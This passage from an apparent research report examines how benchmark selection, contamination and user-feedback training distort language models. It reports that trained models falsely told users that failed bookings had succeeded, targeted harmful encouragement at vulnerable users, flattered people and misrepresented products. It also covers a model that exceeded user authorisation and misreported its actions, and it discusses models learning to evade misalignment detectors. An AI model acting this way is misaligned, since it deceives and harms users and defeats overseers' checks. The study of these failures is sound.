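| Reward model with caution | 82.6% | 81.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Caution alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution removes most of the fall in quality and raises the peak. On BigBench-Hard, caution alone, which ignores the reward and picks the most typical-looking response, beats both methods that use the reward model. Caution therefore helps there mainly by counteracting the reward model, and a team might do better to replace that model. The researchers trained the second network only on answers to GSM8K questions, so the BigBench-Hard results show that it carried over to other material.

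Accuracy also depends on the weight given to caution. In a separate GSM8K comparison at n = 512, it was 72.5 per cent with a weight of 0.2 and 81.0 per cent with a weight of 0.8. Developers need correct answers to find the better weight, but teams often rely on a reward model because they don't have correct answers. The experiments also only selected among finished responses, whereas reinforcement learning could find text that the second network rates as typical but that still gets too high a reward.

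All these methods use ratings that a team already has. The team can also pause training periodically, have people rate the current model's responses and train a new reward model on the results. Gao and colleagues use their curve to calculate the effect of covering the same total distance d in k equal stages, each with a fresh reward model. If the distances add up, the final gold reward is higher than with a single stage by b × d × log k. With the invented constants from earlier and d = 10, one stage gives 1.5 and four stages give 3.6. They didn't test this result, and it can't hold for very many stages because the formula breaks down at short distances. Fresh ratings correct a reward model's mistakes about strange text only if the raters notice what is wrong with the text.

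## Choosing data, settings and checkpoints by benchmark score

Long before reinforcement learning, teams use benchmark scores to decide which text to train on, how large the training steps should be and which checkpoint to continue from.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, made these decisions for a family of language models. The institute published the data, code and intermediate checkpoints along with the finished models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters. The team worked out its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer before applying it to the larger one, so many decisions about the larger model rest on tests of much smaller ones.

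### A test suite for making decisions

The team's development suite has 43 tasks, more than four times as many as it used for the previous version. A wide suite makes it harder to raise the average by getting better at one thing. But small models do no better than chance on many tasks, and the differences between their scores are often smaller than the noise.

The team first grouped the tasks so that it could make decisions about coding in general, for example, rather than about one coding test. It collected 23,000 benchmark scores from 70 models trained by other organisations, and treated two benchmarks as similar if they ranked those models in a similar order. A standard clustering procedure then repeatedly merged the most similar groups. The researchers chose by hand where to stop, and moved a few tasks to keep those with the same format together. This produced six clusters: multiple-choice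 science questions, other multiple-choice questions, questions with free-text answers, mathematics, code, and filling gaps in code.

Grouping tasks into clusters changes what counts as a good model. The results list three mathematics tasks and eleven non-science multiple-choice tasks. The multiple-choice tasks would have almost four times the weight of mathematics in a plain average over tasks, but the two groups have equal weight in an average over clusters.

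For the smallest models, the team replaced accuracy with a measure called bits per byte:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability the model gives to the correct answer) / (length of the answer in bytes)

Suppose two small models are asked when the library in the earlier example opened, and both wrongly answer 1928, scoring 0 for accuracy. One gave the correct answer, 1931, a probability of 1 in 256, and the other gave it 1 in 4,096, so their scores are 8/4 = 2 and 12/4 = 3 bits per byte. The first model is closer to knowing the answer, and the measure shows this long before either model gets the question right. The team checked, using models of many sizes, that these substitutes respond at small scale, where accuracy does not.

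The remaining problem was noise. The last 50 checkpoints of a long training run are nearly the same model, so most of the scatter in their scores is noise. Ten models from different developers, trained with about the same amount of computing, differ in real ability, so the spread of their scores is a rough measure of signal. A team can use a test to make decisions if the spread is 5 points among the ten models and half a point among the 50 checkpoints, but not if both spreads are 2 points.

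After this analysis, the team stopped testing on samples of 1,000 questions and used full question sets where it could. It dropped some benchmarks, including BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models tended to swing between answering mostly yes and mostly no. It also removed CruxEval, which asks a model to predict the inputs or outputs of a program, from the average because it was too noisy, although Ettinger and colleagues describe the skill it measures as relevant and unique. Removing it was statistically sensible, but it changed what the team was selecting for, since a data source that improved only this skill would no longer raise the average.

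### From small trial runs to a data mixture

To choose how much of each kind of text to use in pre-training, the team trained many tiny models. Each had 30 million parameters and was trained on 3 billion tokens in randomly chosen proportions. As a rule of thumb, the team used five models per category of text, or 120 models for 24 web topics. For each task, it fitted a formula that predicts bits per byte from the proportions, then searched for the mixture with the best predicted average. It also limited how often any text could repeat, since the small categories would otherwise run out.

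The resulting mixture contained far more science, mathematics and software pages than the web does. When the team tested it on models with 1 billion parameters, the mixture improved the average by 0.056 bits per byte over the natural proportions. Results got worse on 13 of 54 tasks, none by more than 0.035.

This is an improvement only as measured by the tests. When the team switched to a suite that emphasised question answering, mathematics or coding, the same procedure produced a mixture that favoured that ability. Text on a topic that none of the tasks covers will usually get a smaller share of the mixture, because including it leaves fewer tokens for text that raises a score.

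The method also assumes that the best mixture for a small model is best for a large one. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives a reason to doubt this. It compares three candidate mixtures, one heavy in web text, one in mathematics and one in SFT-style data (instructions with model answers, like those used in supervised fine-tuning). The table shows average scores on 13 benchmarks for the web-heavy and SFT-heavy mixtures.

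| Mixture | Web text | SFT-style data | Measured, 1.5 billion parameters | Predicted, 31.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-heavy | 36.8% | 4.1% | 36.6 | 57.4 |
| SFT-heavy | 23.0% | 13.1% | 40.5 | 55.1 |

The SFT-heavy mixture led at every checkpoint the team tested in the small runs, so its lead was not due to chance. But the predictions for the planned model sizes ranked the mixtures in the opposite order. The researchers made these predictions by training 33 small models on each mixture and fitting curves for how prediction loss falls with model size and training length. They then extended the curves to the planned sizes and converted the losses into benchmark scores, using a formula fitted on earlier experiments. Their explanation is that SFT-style data helps quickly but its benefit soon levels off, while varied web text keeps helping as models grow.

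The team followed the prediction and used a web-heavy mixture. The explanation is plausible, but the team extrapolated the curves to models about 20 times larger, and training runs about 340 times longer, than any used to fit them. It doesn't report training the rejected mixtures at full scale, which would be the only direct test of the choice. The same doubt applies to the swarm for Olmo 3, whose winning mixture was checked at 1 billion parameters and then used at 32 billion.

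After pre-training, the Olmo 3 team gave its models another 100 billion tokens of higher-quality text, a stage it calls midtraining. To test a candidate dataset, it typically continued training a checkpoint on 5 billion tokens of the new data and 5 billion of web text, and compared the result with a checkpoint that had seen 10 billion tokens of web text. For mathematics it considered 25 sources in 80 such trials and kept five. One of them consists of new problems modelled on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH benchmark, 100 for each, and it raised the MATH score by 13.2 points. (Selecting data this way shades into training for a known test format, which a later section covers.)

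Selection by score becomes harder when abilities compete. The team tried two deliberately lopsided mixtures alongside its final one.

| Cluster | Question-answering mixture | Maths, code and reasoning mixture | Final mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, science | 66.3 | 62.5 | 66.4 |
| Multiple choice, other | 78.1 | 69.6 | 77.4 |
| Free-text answers | 72.5 | 65.9 | 73.1 |
| Mathematics | 27.5 | 60.8 | 57.3 |
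| Code | 11.9 | 35.6 | 31.2 |
| Filling gaps in code | 0.1 | 37.7 | 31.7 |

Ettinger and colleagues judged that the final mixture struck a healthy balance. It also has the higher plain average across the six rows, at 56.2 against 55.4 for the maths and code mixture. If mathematics and code counted double, however, the maths and code mixture would lead by 53.6 to 53.2. The benchmark scores don't determine which weighting is right, because that depends on what the model is for.

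### How much of a winning score is luck

The first section showed that the best of many noisy scores overstates the winner's quality. For a benchmark, the number of questions largely determines by how much. If a checkpoint has a 60 per cent chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) = 0.022, or about 2.2 points

The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. So if a team tests 20 equally good checkpoints whose errors are independent with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, the highest-scoring one will look about 1.87 × 2.2 = 4.1 points better than it is, and the team could mistake that for a real improvement.

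The errors are correlated, though, because all the checkpoints answer the same questions. If the set contains many easy ones, every score rises and the ranking doesn't change. Only questions that some checkpoints get right and others get wrong can separate them. Two checkpoints with independent errors would get different results on 48 per cent of the questions (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), whereas neighbouring checkpoints from one run might differ on 10 per cent. The apparent lead is proportional to the square root of this share.

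| Questions on which two checkpoints differ | Best of 20 looks better by, 500 questions | Best of 20 looks better by, 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 48% (independent errors) | 4.1 points | 1.3 points |
| 20% | 2.6 points | 0.8 points |
| 10% | 1.9 points | 0.6 points |
| 5% | 1.3 points | 0.4 points |

If the checkpoints are equally good, choosing the one that scored highest by chance only inflates the reported score. The choice does harm when a worse checkpoint or dataset scores highest because of noise.

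Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how much checkpoint selection improves scores. They fine-tuned models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on small datasets, saved 10 to 31 checkpoints per run, chose among them using one set of questions, and tested the choice on another. The median gap between the best and worst checkpoint of a run was 3.5 points. But on mathematics, choosing the checkpoint that was most accurate on about 300 validation questions gained only 0.01 points over keeping the last one (95 per cent interval −0.33 to +0.35).

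Increasing the number of validation questions from 32 to about 300 improved the chosen checkpoint by only 0.32 points. Choosing by the lowest prediction loss on model answers, a common habit, gave checkpoints that were 0.70 points worse than the last one. New runs on common-sense questions showed the same pattern. These were all short fine-tuning runs. The last checkpoint may be a worse choice in a long reinforcement learning run, because quality can fall during training, as earlier sections showed. Still, the results show that a visible spread between checkpoints is poor evidence that a team can find the best one.

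Better measurement reduces the noise. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, borrow a method from adaptive school examinations, which give each student questions suited to their level. From the results of 102 existing models, they estimate the difficulty b of each question and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, a. A model of ability θ then answers correctly with probability

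p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

and the question provides a² × p × (1 − p) units of information about the model's ability. With a = 1, a question that the model has an even chance of getting right provides 0.25 units, while one it gets right 95 per cent of the time provides 0.05. The program picks the most informative question, updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the next.

They tested this on checkpoints from six pre-training runs. With an earlier method that used 50 fixed questions per benchmark, the total up-and-down movement in scores was about 19 times their net change over training. With 50 adaptive questions, it was 6.5 times. Adaptive questions therefore let a team compare neighbouring checkpoints with much more confidence, but only on the ability that the benchmark measures.

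Developers can also average candidate models instead of picking one. The Olmo 3 team ran midtraining twice for the 32-billion-parameter model, with different random seeds, and averaged the resulting weights. The merged model scored 2.9 and 1.6 points higher in mathematics than the two originals, so the team kept it. The team still chose by score, but with three candidates and a consistent gain across several clusters, luck is a less likely explanation for the improvement.

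### When the training data contains the test

Chance errors partly cancel as a team adds questions, but contamination can favour the same option every time. Suppose a team is comparing two datasets for a model that scores 60 per cent on a benchmark. Dataset A does not improve the model's ability, but it contains 6 per cent of the benchmark questions with their answers. If the model memorises them, it correctly answers the 40 per cent of them that it would otherwise have got wrong, so its score rises by 2.4 points to 62.4. Dataset B has no leaked questions and improves the model's real ability by 2 points, raising its score to 62. If the team chooses by score, it picks A and loses the real improvement.

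Developers can remove leaked benchmark questions from their data before training. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two open models, NVIDIA checked every source of its midtraining data for leaks from SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, two benchmarks that test software work. It then used versions of the same benchmarks to measure whether midtraining had helped, so any leak the check missed could have made the new data look better than it was.

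To measure how much leaked benchmark data changes scores, Ettinger and colleagues repeated a full midtraining run for Olmo 3 with and without it. The leaked data included complete test sets found in public instruction datasets. Removing it substantially lowered scores on some benchmarks, including the reading comprehension tests DROP and SQuAD. Part of this drop may reflect a real loss of skill, because the team also removed training examples for these tests, which can teach a skill as well as leak answers.

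On other benchmarks the leak didn't raise scores. Scores on a set of hard coding problems stayed near zero with or without the leak. GSM8K, a school mathematics test, had leaked completely, yet the model did better on it after the team removed the leak. Ettinger and colleagues cite an explanation from the developers of Marin, another open model, that the leaked copies were formatted differently from the test. Because the effect varies between benchmarks, a team can't correct for contamination by subtracting a fixed amount from each score.

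The team also cannot rely on the usual training metrics to reveal leaked benchmark questions. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that when a model trains on leaked questions, its loss falls and its accuracy rises, just as they would if it had learned the subject. To detect the leak, the team has to test the model on questions outside the training data, such as withheld variants of the benchmark or questions written after data collection ended.

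Later training can hide signs that a model was trained on test questions. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes experiments that added copies of the MATH test set to pre-training data. With a single copy, models did better than the fitted scaling curves predicted for unlimited compute on clean data. Further training on fresh text weakened the effect, and supervised fine-tuning could lower the test score by overwriting memorised answers. A developer who picks checkpoints by score would then reject the fine-tuned checkpoint, even if its real ability had improved. The largest model in these experiments had only 344 million parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in current systems.

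Developers now routinely remove leaked benchmark text from training data, but they don't catch all of it. The K2-Horizon team scanned its data for eight-token sequences that also occur in benchmark questions, scored the overlaps and removed 88,625 documents. Contaminated documents made up at most 0.026 per cent of any dataset. As *K2-Horizon* acknowledges, the scan can't find a question that someone has paraphrased or translated. This is a greater concern with synthetic training data, because language models write much of it, often by rewording existing text.

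### Comparing development and held-out scores

A held-out evaluation guards against luck and unintentional tailoring, provided nobody uses it to make decisions. The Olmo 3 team set aside four benchmarks: MMLU Pro for knowledge, DeepMind Math for mathematics, LBPP for code and BBH for reasoning. The team didn't run them on its models until release.

If the team had tailored its model to the development suite, the model should do worse against its rivals on the held-out tests than on the suite itself. The table shows how many points the 32-billion-parameter base model leads or trails five other models by in the two areas where the team put the most effort.

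| Olmo 3 32B compared with | Maths, development | Maths, held-out | Code, development | Code, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | +8.0 | +7.6 | +19.2 | +13.6 |
| Marin 32B | +12.6 | +2.9 | +8.9 | +4.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −1.3 | −0.8 | −1.9 | +4.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.1 | −10.7 | +3.4 | +10.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | −2.8 | −11.1 | −8.6 | −18.5 |

Olmo 3's improvement over the previous version, OLMo 2, largely carries over to the held-out tests, so the team's choices did more than fit the development questions. In mathematics, there are some signs of tailoring to those questions. On the held-out tests, Olmo 3's lead over Marin falls from 12.6 points to 2.9, and a tie with Llama becomes a deficit of 10.7. Among the twelve models the team compared, Olmo 3 falls from fifth to seventh in mathematics and rises from sixth to fourth in code.

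The comparison is limited because ten points on one test may represent a larger difference in ability than ten on another. The rivals' training data may also resemble a particular held-out test. For example, Gaperon 8B, a small open model, scores 16.9 on the development mathematics tasks, compared with 54.7 for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, but Gaperon leads 34.1 to 23.7 on the held-out test. With one held-out benchmark per ability, it's hard to tell whether a gap comes from tailoring or from a difference between the tests.

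A cleaner design would split each benchmark at random, make decisions on one half and report the score on the other. Any systematic gap between the halves would then come from selection. But a model that had become good at the style of one benchmark would do well on both halves, a problem that separate tests can catch. The four held-out tests cover only abilities that the team was already trying to improve, so they can't show what the whole suite leaves out.

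### Selecting on a score and training on it

Selection optimises for a score less strongly than training does. Choosing among 20 checkpoints can carry at most log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, of information from the test into the model. By contrast, NVIDIA trained a model for reasoning using 80 reinforcement learning updates, each based on 4,096 graded responses, for a total of 327,680 scores. Many of those scores have little effect, but there are still far more of them than the 20 used to choose a checkpoint.

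Selection is also limited to models that already exist. If none of the 20 checkpoints exploits a flaw in the test, choosing among them won't create one that does. Reinforcement learning makes a response that exploits the flaw more likely, then samples from the changed policy and reinforces whatever scores even higher. By the previous section's measure, choosing the best of 20 samples gives a KL divergence of at most about 2 nats from the original distribution, however bad the test is.

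This difference is the basis for an argument about misalignment detectors on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. These detectors test whether a model has goals its developers wouldn't want. The argument is that developers should keep the detector out of training and use it only for validation. If it flags a finished model, they should discard the model and try another training method.

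Suppose a method produces a sound model 20 per cent of the time, and the detector passes 90 per cent of sound models and 5 per cent of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, 180 sound ones and 40 misaligned ones would pass, so a model that passes has an 82 per cent chance of being sound. If the developers instead train against the detector, the model may become sound or may learn to avoid detection. In the worst case, every model learns to pass without changing its goals, and a model that passes has only the original 20 per cent chance of being sound.

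The reply is that the effects of repeated selection accumulate. In the example, a model that passes would have an 82 per cent chance of being sound even after the developers had discarded a hundred others, but only because we assumed they know how often their method works. Suppose instead they think it equally likely that the method works 20 per cent of the time and that it never works. If the first model passes, its chance of being sound is 67 per cent. If ten fail and the eleventh passes, the chance is only 31 per cent, because the failures make it more likely that the method never works, in which case the pass is false.

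The developers will also learn from the failures. If they respond to each one by changing the data in whatever way seems to stop the detector from flagging a problem, they are doing slowly and by hand what training against the detector does automatically. They get far fewer attempts, so the argument for using the detector for validation still holds, but it weakens with each attempt.

Many small choices based on a benchmark score can together inflate it substantially. Suppose a test has 500 yes-or-no questions whose correct answers are random, so no model can truly do better than 50 per cent. A team generates 100 sets of random guesses and scores each one. The best set will get about 56 per cent. The team can get a higher score by keeping every set that scores above half, reversing the answers in the rest, and taking a majority vote across all 100. Each set is then right about 51.8 per cent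 of the time on average, and the vote gets about 64 per cent, though it would still get about 50 per cent on new questions. Developers do something similar when they test many small changes separately and combine those that raised the score, although some of those changes are real improvements.

Selecting by benchmark score can also influence later training. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes training several specialist models and then teaching the final model to match their token probabilities. NVIDIA used benchmark accuracy to guide its choice of checkpoint for the specialist in using image tools. The scores therefore affected what the final model learned, although they were never used as a reward.

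In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published the reusable holdout, a method for safely reusing held-out data. The team can access the held-out set only through a program, which compares each submitted model's scores on the development and held-out data. If the scores are close, the program returns only the development score, so the team learns almost nothing about the held-out questions. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. The number of safe queries can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided only a limited number of them reveal a gap.

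The guarantee requires the development and held-out data to be random samples from the same source. It would work for a single benchmark split at random, but not for a suite like Olmo 3's, where the held-out tests differ from the development tests and we should expect a gap between the scores. The practical safeguard for such a suite is to look at the held-out scores as rarely as possible. This safeguard weakens once a team has published the scores and started on its next model, because the team already knows where the last one did badly.

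## User feedback, dashboards and the decision to release

After training and selecting a model, the developer runs another round of checks before releasing it, and some of these depend on users. OpenAI described its checks in May 2025, in its post-mortem on the ChatGPT update that flattered people.

### Checks before a release

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Effect on a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on fixed datasets | Evidence that the model was useful |
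| Spot checks | How the model felt to in-house experts who spent time using it | A judgement that managers could overrule |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users | Could block it |
| Hallucination and deception tests | Invented facts and misleading answers | Mostly tracked progress |
| A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side choices and patterns of use among a small number of users | Evidence that users liked the model |

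The company also tested whether its most advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and had people inside and outside the company try to make them behave badly.

If a model treated an ordinary user badly, staff were most likely to find out from the spot checks, which they called "vibe checks", or from the A/B test. No check measured sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Researchers at OpenAI were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process.

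### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The April update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the memory feature (which carries facts about a user from one conversation to the next) and an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

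A reward can lose influence even when it stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary reward scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings count for 30 per cent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.71 to 0.69. If memory then lets the model tailor its praise, and this raises the flattering answer's thumbs score to 1.0, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.71. With memory but no thumbs reward, the honest answer would have stayed 0.2 ahead, so a team that tested the thumbs reward and memory separately would have seen nothing wrong.

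The candidate model did well on the offline evaluations, including most of those that tested behaviour, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly named sycophancy, a risk staff had discussed for a while, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh the good results against the testers' vague unease, and launched the update.

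The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had shown that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. As well as flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to a Bloomberg report retold in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, it also encouraged someone who pretended to have an eating disorder.

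The events are better established than their causes. In the post-mortem, OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says only that each change may have played a part. A direct test would be to retrain the model without the thumbs reward, keep everything else the same and compare the two versions, but the post-mortem reports no such run. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement, published earlier the same week, gave a simpler explanation: the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. The post-mortem adds that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that there is no evidence of a broad effect.

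Whatever the cause, the A/B test was poorly suited to detecting the problem because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were now part of the reward. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings should do well on such a test whether it gets them by helping people or by flattering them.

### How user metrics steer a model

A forum post, *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them*, argues that an A/B test can act like training even when no reward includes users' clicks. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, with rewards of 0 or 1, the program changes the model's weights only after a response that scored 1. A company applies a similar filter when it tests each update on users and keeps only the updates that improve retention.

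The comparison is loose, because an A/B test only accepts or rejects changes that staff made for other reasons. But small biases can still add up, as they do when a team selects repeatedly by benchmark score. Suppose proposed updates vary at random in how flattering they make the model, and flattery correlates with retention at 0.3. If the company ships the half with better retention, the average shipped update will be 0.24 standard deviations more flattering than the average proposal. GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year. Five updates chosen this way would add 1.2 standard deviations of flattery, even if nobody at the company intended it.

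Press reports suggest that users' choices had shaped GPT-4o well before April 2025. A Wall Street Journal article, *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, cites people involved in training the model, who said it learned from comparisons that ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day. OpenAI internally called this LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions that relied heavily on it improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning but did very well with users, so the tests and the user comparisons were evidently measuring different things.

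In a later memo, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked staff for "better use of user signals". Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, which relays the Journal's reporting, takes this to mean that the company was pursuing engagement even if that led to more sycophancy. But the phrase could also mean learning to discount clicks that reward flattery, and it is too vague to tell which Altman meant.

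After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should reduce flattery that people tire of, but perhaps not flattery they grow attached to. When the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, some users protested, partly because they found GPT-5.2 cold. Fortune (2026) estimates that about 100,000 people, or 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users, still used GPT-4o every day. They may have stayed because it helped them or because they had come to depend on it, and a retention figure would be the same in both cases.

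### Experiments on training for approval

Five months before the April update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, they trained the model on conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then collected new conversations with the updated version.

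In one setting, a user asks the model to book a ticket and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to rate the model lower when it admitted the error. After training, the model told users the booking had succeeded, or raised doubts about whether they should travel. The researchers then had a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The false confirmations stopped, but the model steered users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

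They also tried making only 2 per cent of users "gameable", meaning that these users would reward harmful encouragement. In therapy-style conversations, the trained model encouraged harmful plans with those users and behaved normally with the rest. It could identify them using background text that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the result also held when the text contained other cues.

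This would be easy to miss on a dashboard. Suppose the gameable 2 per cent of users go from giving a thumbs-up 20 per cent of the time to 90 per cent, while everybody else stays at 60. The overall rate rises from 59.2 to 60.6 per cent, which looks like a modest success. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't help either, because the model trained with 2 per cent gameable users scored the same as the original. Adding safety data throughout training improved the scores on these tests without removing much of the harmful behaviour.

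No real users took part, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harm. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how many real people give such feedback. It does show that even a very small minority of users giving it could affect what the model learns.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied the effects of training models on audience approval in competitive settings. Two small open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Twenty simulated people compared two versions of each message, and the researchers trained each model on the version most of them preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what each audience member thought of the messages. The researchers then used GPT-4o to check the messages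 for false or harmful content.

The table gives the results for text feedback. The win rate is the share of head-to-head contests that the trained model won against the original, so 50 per cent would mean no gain.

| Task and model | Trained model's win rate | Harm measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
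| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In a typical failure, a pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. These changes sound larger in the abstract, which reports a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. That figure is Llama's increase from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent, and the abstract pairs it with a 6.3 per cent sales gain that came from the other training method. With 1,024 products in the test set and one pitch for each, misrepresentation rose from about 23 pitches to 27, a difference that chance could easily produce. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose from about 17 posts to 49, which is much harder to explain by chance.

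Most of the other measures, including populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, also rose. But disinformation fell for Llama on social media, and Qwen's misrepresentation rose under both methods although its sales barely improved. The results fit a general decline in factual accuracy better than a fixed trade-off between honesty and sales. In the one check with real people, participants chose the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent), so the gain in persuasion carried over from simulated buyers to people.

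### What sycophancy does to users

The best evidence about real people comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), which first measured how often 11 leading models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. On 3,027 requests for everyday advice, the models did so 48 per cent more often than human advisers. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had voted the writer in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. On 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, they endorsed the act 47 per cent of the time.

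The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* gives the example of someone who left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins and asked whether this was wrong. The top answer on Reddit explained that visitors are meant to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o answered "No" and praised the person's intention to clean up.

The study's summary figure is that models endorse users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans do. The 49 appears to be an average difference in percentage points, because humans endorsed none of the forum posts, which the researchers had chosen because readers condemned them, and a ratio can't be calculated from zero. The rates also leave out replies that took no clear side. On the harmful statements, the median model took a side in only 1,432 of 6,560 cases, so explicit endorsements made up roughly a tenth of all replies. The remaining replies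 could still be harmful, since people in the study often read neutral answers as approval.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, people imagined themselves in a conflict where online readers had judged them to be wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. The table compares people who received endorsement with those who received criticism.

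| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, adviser described as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about their own conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

In letters to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received endorsement. The effect on judgment was about the same whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and whether people thought it came from a human or an AI. A test that measured only tone, which had worried some of OpenAI's testers, would therefore miss the effect.

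Participants nevertheless rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. In the two experiments where participants knew throughout that they were dealing with an AI, they were also 13 per cent more willing to return to the endorsing model. Thumbs-up ratings would therefore favour that model.

Raters can't mark down a harm they haven't noticed, and people often described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "honest". The harm may also appear only later. The Decoder cites an analysis by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, of 1.5 million conversations. Users at first gave good ratings to some that undermined their own judgment. Some of the people affected never rate anything. If a chatbot persuades someone that they needn't apologise to a friend, the friend's view isn't among the ratings, and better ways of combining ratings can't make up for that.

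The experiments had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more doubtful than they would otherwise have been. In the live chats, no outsider had judged who was at fault, and some participants who became surer of themselves may have been right. The study also measured what people said they would do, mostly straight after a single exchange. The effects were smallest in the live chats, which are closest to ordinary use.

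### What user feedback catches

Developers still have good reasons to listen to users. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and users find failures too rare for testers to encounter. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 conversations. If twenty experts each hold 500 conversations, there is about a 10 per cent chance that any of them will see it. A million ordinary conversations should produce about ten cases.

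Users also show what the product is used for. In the post-mortem, OpenAI admits that it hadn't made deeply personal advice a primary focus, although people were increasingly using ChatGPT for it. Mathematics and coding tests would never have revealed this use. User feedback was also among the signals that exposed the problem with the April update within days, after the experts had failed to identify it.

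The same feedback had helped cause the problem, if OpenAI's early assessment is right. When developers use a click as an alarm, someone reads the conversation and can see whether the user disliked the answer because it was wrong or because it was true but unwelcome. Training on the click as a reward changes the model's weights without anyone checking why the user gave it. Using feedback mainly as an alarm is slower and gives up some of the personalisation that makes feedback attractive for training, but it keeps the clicks more useful as a check on the finished model.

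### From a rollback to a shelved model

In its post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to the release process. It also planned to give more weight to spot checks, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It is hard to tell from outside how fully the company carried out these commitments.

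A decision about seventeen months later is at least consistent with the main one. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests of the model's behaviour. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, though OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, didn't say which.

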